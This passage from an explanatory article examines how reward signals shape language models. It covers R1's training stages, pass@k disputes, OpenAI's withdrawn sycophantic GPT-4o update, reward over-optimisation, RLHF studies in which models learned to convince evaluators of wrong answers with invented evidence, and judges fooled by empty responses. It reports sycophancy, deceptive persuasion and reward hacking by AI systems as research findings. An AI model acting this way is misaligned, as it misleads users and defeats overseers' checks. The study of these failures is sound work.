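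| R1 | RL with program checks and reward models | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard consist of open-ended requests, and an LLM judge compares a model's answers with another model's. They cover writing along with many other kinds of chat, so they do not score prose separately.

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most useful for judging transfer, because the main change was RL on checkable reasoning tasks. AIME accuracy rose by 15 points, while AlpacaEval rose by less than 6 and ArenaHard fell by almost 4. Guo and colleagues concluded that this training had a limited effect on tests of user preference. This is only one run, and both chat tests depend on a judge, but the difference between the AIME and chat results is large.

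In the last stage, by contrast, AIME barely changed, while AlpacaEval rose by about 25 points and ArenaHard by about 17. Training still included program-checked tasks, but these had done little to raise chat scores between Dev1 and Dev2, so the new instructions and reward models are a more likely cause of the gains.

Some of this improvement may reflect what LLM judges prefer. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers to produce training data for the helpfulness reward model, using the same prompt format as ArenaHard. To limit known biases, the developers had V3 judge each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, kept only clear preferences and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall. Even so, R1 was trained using one model's judgements and then evaluated using similar judgements from another model.

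Human votes provide some independent evidence. In January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. This result covers only the finished model, so it can't show which training stage was responsible.

The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference rewards only in the final 400. They had found that longer training with these rewards kept raising the helpfulness score while performance on Codeforces fell, an example of the over-optimization that reward models can cause. The paper describes RL at scale as an unsolved problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build. For those tasks, the developers trained R1 with example answers and a few hundred steps of RL.

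### New ability or greater reliability

R1-Zero's AIME result shows that RL made correct answers much more common, but not whether RL gave the model new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.

Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. With a large k, pass@k can therefore be high even when the model rarely finds a solution.

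RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 1%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared publicly available RL-trained models with the base models they were trained from. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

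The base models do not appear to have been guessing. The researchers read solutions to the hardest questions the models had answered correctly. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had answered 25 such questions, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised performance at every value of k they examined. DeepSeek had earlier found that a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale RL and 72.6% after training on R1's solutions.

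The models in this study were far smaller than R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, and the researchers left open whether a model given more RL could eventually surpass its base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports their conclusion, reporting that RLVR changed a model's final choice of words but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the inference from a falling pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate of 1/8 already implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so lower its chances of solving other problems. Most updates in standard RLVR are on problems of this kind.

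A 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that the base model had solved became unsolvable.

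In another run, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all of its attempts had failed. Its pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no correct attempts to reinforce, so the updates must have worked by making the observed wrong answers less likely, which made other answers more likely. GRPO can't learn from these problems because its advantages are all zero when every attempt fails.

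These results show that a lower total can hide real gains, but they don't prove that the newly solved problems were impossible for the model before training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, and no finite number of failures can rule out an even lower success rate.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing successes. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they found problems at the limit of a model's ability, showed the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method includes imitation of a teacher, the result can't show that RL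 alone adds ability, but it suggests that a few good examples can help RL do so.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reconciliation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes common and others rare, and then applied GRPO. Practice on the rare classes at first increased the share of images the network could get right at least once in several attempts, but this share later fell because the network was forgetting the common classes.

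Their experiments on language models gave a similar result. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them hurt performance on easy ones. On an unfamiliar task, a model has few existing solutions to lose, so the new ones it learns raise pass@k. In mathematics, which base models already do well, the losses can outweigh the gains. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), likewise reports that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

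The dispute's practical importance depends on whether someone can recognise a correct attempt. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and an automatic check are most valuable on problems a model solves only occasionally. A model that can no longer solve these problems is less useful for that kind of search, even if its first answers improve. No program can pick the best of 256 drafts of a short story or a business plan, so the quality of the first draft matters more.

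### AI mathematics in late 2026

DeepSeek had to leave out proofs, but AI has since had striking success with them. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in the language of the proof checker Lean, probably more than people have ever written in it. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof passed several checkers. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

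In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) calls Lean's step-by-step check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument is convincing. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

A proof can pass this check and still be useless to a reader. Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". R1-Zero had a milder form of the same problem. In both cases the answer was correct, but the checker did not measure how well it was explained.

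No proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been known for 167 years, so Claude can't have copied one from its pretraining data. But Claude worked with Alpöge, who, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), began with an easier setting and steered the work towards another in which he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

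Anthropic has published much less about Claude's training than DeepSeek has about R1's. Outsiders can't compare Claude with its base model or see which rewards it was trained on, so they can't tell how much of its mathematical ability came from verifiable rewards.

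## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' ratings

DeepSeek kept R1's training on preference rewards short to limit over-optimisation. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew the new version within days. The company's automatic tests had not detected a problem.

### A model that agreed too much

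OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg example repeated in the news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

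The update combined several changes, including to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

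OpenAI has not published how it weighted the rewards, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If they make up 50%, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though the scores from each reward have not changed.

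The ratings may not have been the only cause. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like the new model. However, the trial relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged, so a model that had learned to please people would probably pass.

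Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing. OpenAI describes hands-on testing as partly a matter of "judgment and taste", so under the new process a few people can overrule favourable statistics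 on the basis of taste.

### From ratings to a reward

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so a developer could train a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to receive one. OpenAI has not explained exactly how it turned thumbs into a reward. The best-documented method uses comparisons between answers instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt, so each ranking provided 6 to 36 pairs.

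The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, the developers assumed that the difference between two rewards equals the log odds that a rater prefers the first answer:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = r_A − r_B

Solving for P gives the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

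Training tries to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability, so the loss on one pair is:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log( 1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected) )

Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to the answer that a rater chose and 1.5 to the one she rejected. The probability P it assigns to her choice is then 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Raising the chosen reward or lowering the rejected one reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − P = 0.62. A gradient step of size one therefore moves each reward by 0.62, to 1.62 and 0.88, which raises the probability to 0.68 and cuts the loss to 0.39. If the chosen answer had already been three points ahead, the same step would have moved each reward by only 0.05. In practice, training adjusts the reward model's parameters, so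 each step also shifts the rewards of other answers.

When raters disagree, the loss is lowest if the predicted probability that a rater prefers each answer matches the share who do. If 73% prefer A, its reward ends up about 1.0 above B's, and if 95% prefer it, about 2.9 above. The difference depends on how many raters prefer A, which may have little to do with how much better A is. A small improvement that every rater notices can therefore raise the reward more than a large one that most raters miss.

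Raters often disagree. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who produced none of it, agreed on 77.3%. Random choices would agree on 50%. If all pairs were equally difficult, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of the raters. The models predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, so most of what they learned also applied to raters they had not been trained on.

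### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of answers. As RL changes the language model, its new answers become less like the ones people compared, and the predicted ratings become less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train other reward models, nearly all much smaller. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and scored its answers with the large reward model, treating those scores as true quality.

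They defined the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence. Under RL, true quality followed this curve:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and this β is not the penalty weight in the earlier training formula. Quality stops rising where the slope, α − β log d − β, reaches zero. This happens at d = e^(α/β − 1). Illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4 give the following curve:

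| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | True quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | +1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | +1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The small reward model's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d. At a distance of 15, a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress, even though the model had become worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and RL will then train the model to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

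Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not improve quality at any given distance from the starting model and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem in those methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew with √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log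 M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with log M.

Developers can limit over-optimisation by combining several reward models, scoring uncertain answers cautiously or collecting new ratings as the model changes. But all three studies used a model as the final judge of quality, so their results describe the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. Even if a reward model predicted people's ratings perfectly, there would still be a gap between what people approve of and what is good.

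### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this second gap on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions for each task and compared the model's answers before and after RL.

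For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students usually wrote a few simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
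|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were barely more accurate. After RL, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of. The students' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the programs were correct (0.49), which suggests that the students made some of the same mistakes.

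Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code had cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was given none of the story, so it couldn't recognise a correct answer. Since the language model usually couldn't work one out either, training could improve almost nothing except how persuasively it wrote.

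Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

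Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but better evidence of what can happen when a reward can't measure truth. The original team defended the missing information as realistic, since people with limited time can't check everything either. Developers can fix the problem in a reading task by supplying the whole story. But judging a business strategy may require knowing what will happen over the next two years, which nobody can tell a rater.

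*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between approval and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

### How strongly people favour agreement

These experiments concern persuasion, while GPT-4o's fault was agreeing with users too much. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But agreement is often appropriate, because users are often right.

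*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In three sets of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Much of this preference concerned valid claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people still preferred the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment they preferred the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points.

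Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula gives agreement a reward advantage of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. With a weight of 0.05, it agrees more than 90% of the time.

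*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analysed this effect mathematically and tested it on public reward models. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

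They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake, but they did not test this. The suspected effect would apply directly to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is consistent with the results from Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, though the three datasets differ in other ways too.

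Sycophancy can also come from other stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three measures after each stage. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned from example answers. Preference training increased it in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Verifiable rewards do not necessarily prevent sycophancy either. OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, and then to 93.5% after a stage that used verifiable rewards.

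These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used compared pairs directly instead of RL on a reward model. The findings make it less likely that human ratings explain sycophancy in general, but they do not rule out OpenAI's account of the update, which added live users' ratings to the training of a model already in use.

### What ratings capture

People can rate almost any answer, including a poem, a condolence letter or a plan for changing careers. They can respond to tone, clarity and relevance without defining them. But a rating reflects only what the person notices at the time. A user may give a career plan a thumbs-up within seconds, long before finding out whether it was good advice.

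Even so, ratings contain information that automatic checks miss. About 57% of the requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. Raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version trained only on example answers. Both versions were the same size and were trained on the same examples, so the gain came mainly from the later training on ratings. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, most of them easy to score automatically. Raters preferred InstructGPT to those models 78% and 79% of the time. That comparison is less clear, because InstructGPT was also trained on requests like those in the test.

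These results show that ratings can teach a model things that people value but no program can measure. They rely on raters' approval too, though, so they can't show whether the preferred answers proved useful later. They also aren't evidence of transfer from checkable tasks, because InstructGPT was trained directly on open-ended requests.

Human judgement also exposed the fault in GPT-4o. Expert testers noticed something wrong before the release, and users complained within days, although the offline tests looked good. Both groups had spent time with the model, whereas each rating used for the reward was a click on one answer.

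## Rubrics as Rewards: training on a language model's grades

A user who gives medical advice a thumbs-up may not know what good advice should include. A rubric lists what it should include, and a language model can check an answer against that list in seconds. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such rubrics to compute the reward for RL on medical and scientific questions.

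### Turning a rubric into a reward

The researchers at Scale AI, a data company, collected about 20,000 questions in each field, with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for medicine, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote those for science. For each question, the model read the reference answer and listed what a good response needs, using criteria a judge could apply without outside knowledge. The researchers asked for 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, and the average rubric had 7.5. The model also labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid).

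During training, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version of the method, the judge marked each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is the mark for criterion j and wⱼ is its weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earned a pitfall's weight by avoiding the pitfall. If a rubric's only criterion is one that a program can check, such as whether a sum equals 129, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

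One medical question concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table below applies four of the seven criteria in this rubric to four invented answers:

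| Criterion | Weight | A: right dose, no explanation | B: good explanation, no dose | C: right dose, good explanation | D: full 780 mEq, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the condition is severe (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
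| Does not recommend the full amount without a warning (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| **Advantage under GRPO** | | +0.16 | +0.16 | +1.23 | −1.56 |

Training on these scores would make C more likely and D less likely, as a doctor would want. But A and B earn the same reward, even though B leaves out the dose the question asks for. In a weighted sum, meeting several minor criteria can make up for missing a major one.

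In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall grade from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can mark B down heavily for the missing dose. But developers can't see how much each criterion contributed to the grade.

### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues compared these rewards with grades from 1 to 10 that a judge gave without a rubric. Models trained on overall grades based on a rubric scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, so the differences in percentage points are smaller. A separate rubric for each question worked better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise.

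A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in this comparison were overall grades.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
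| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Part of the benefit therefore depends on someone having already answered the question well. Developers can find such answers for medical questions, but they would have more trouble finding one for a new company's strategy.

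The physicians' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones. But *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that when physicians edited model-drafted rubrics, the edited versions trained better models. It attributes the improvement to removing ambiguous and badly specified criteria.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's preferences. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because it has an answer key. Neither result shows that practice on checkable tasks improves work that no program can score. The GPQA-Diamond result shows transfer in the opposite direction, from written answers graded by a judge to questions that a program can score. HealthBench tested the same kind of work that the model had practised.

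### Tying the judge to checkable work

An LLM judge allows a model to be trained directly on hard-to-check work, but only if the judge can recognise good work. Developers have tried to improve judges by training them on tasks with known answers or expert scores.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. On subjective tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2 acts as its own critic, ranking its answers by comparing them in pairs using several rubrics. The critic first learned from preference data from humans and other sources. During RL, Moonshot kept updating it with the model's latest attempts at checkable tasks, which a program had graded. Moonshot wanted this training to improve the critic's judgement of essays and stories too, and to keep its standards up to date as the writing improved.

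DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training but later trained a grader for them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this grader, which reads a proof in ordinary mathematical language, lists its faults and scores it. A complete proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

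A grader could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing faults to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, again using expert scores, to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's verdict. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. The second model measured this improvement, so the figure is not independent.

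The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Leaving aside a check on format, its reward is:

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy term depends on both the score the writer gives its own proof and whether the faults it lists are real. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment correctly identifies its faults, and nothing if the self-assessment rates it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Finding mistakes therefore raises the writer's reward, and fixing them raises it much more.

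As the proofs became harder to grade, DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each one and used the second model to confirm the faults the grader found. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels entirely replaced the experts' labels. Mathematicians judged the final results and gave the model full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results required a large search, in which the model wrote 64 proofs of a problem, had each one graded 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

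Both designs rely on transfer in the model that judges rather than the model that writes. Kimi K2 can practise writing essays, so its writing skill doesn't have to come from mathematics, but some of its critic's judgement does. DeepSeek's grader has an easier task, because it only has to apply what it learned from expert-scored proofs to harder proofs in the same subject. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that a trained judge can replace an answer key in mathematics, but weak evidence that such a judge could assess an essay.

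In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 RL runs to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or decline to answer. A judge's knowledge of particular answers barely helped the models with new questions, but its errors about a whole category of questions had a much larger effect. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. Factual recall differs from writing or strategy, but the result suggests that a model may pick up a judge's consistent biases more readily than its detailed knowledge.

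### Using a model's own judgement

Toner could recognise a good logo without being able to design one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested whether language models are similarly better at judging fiction than at writing it, and whether they can learn from that advantage.

They first had a model write N stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and select the one that won most often. The gap between judging and producing is V(N) − G, where V(N) is the average quality of the selected story and G is the average quality of a single story. A model that selected at random would have a gap of zero. GPT-5.2, which was used to measure quality, preferred the selected stories to single stories more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

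The researchers then used this judgement as a reward. For each prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the starting model compared them in pairs on a single criterion, such as plot. A story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added another criterion. The newest criterion received half the weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. For example, a story that won 5 of 7 comparisons on the first criterion, 3 of 7 on the second and 6 of 7 on the newest received a reward of 0.25 × 5/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.5 × 6/7, or about 0.71.

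They chose 100 steps because when models trained on one criterion for longer, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Similarly, when a model trained on a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version did not improve steadily.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence of real improvement. The method needed no stronger model and no human ratings during training, although people had to write the criteria. The annotators did not compare the method with a fixed rubric. That comparison relied on GPT-5.2, which preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, against 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric.

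Comparing answers in pairs accounted for most of this difference, since it raised the win rate to 69.6% even when the model received all the criteria at once. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually mattered more. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 13.4% for adding criteria gradually without paired comparisons and 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can reliably mark many health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, by looking at one answer at a time, so comparing answers helps less.

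*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes another way to keep a model from adapting too closely to one rubric, which is to leave out some criteria at random during training. Motwani and colleagues tested a version of this idea, which raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% on one fiction test but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

### Answers that fool the judge

A judge can give a high grade to an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these responses even though it had been given the correct answers.

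The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, including a single colon and a blank space. On a set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 less than 1%. GPT-4o did worse on some other sets, accepting a colon up to 35% of the time. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

The researchers then trained new judges to reject empty responses. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it wrong, and added these examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. The new judges almost never accepted the ten empty responses, although none of the ten had appeared in training. The smaller judge also agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

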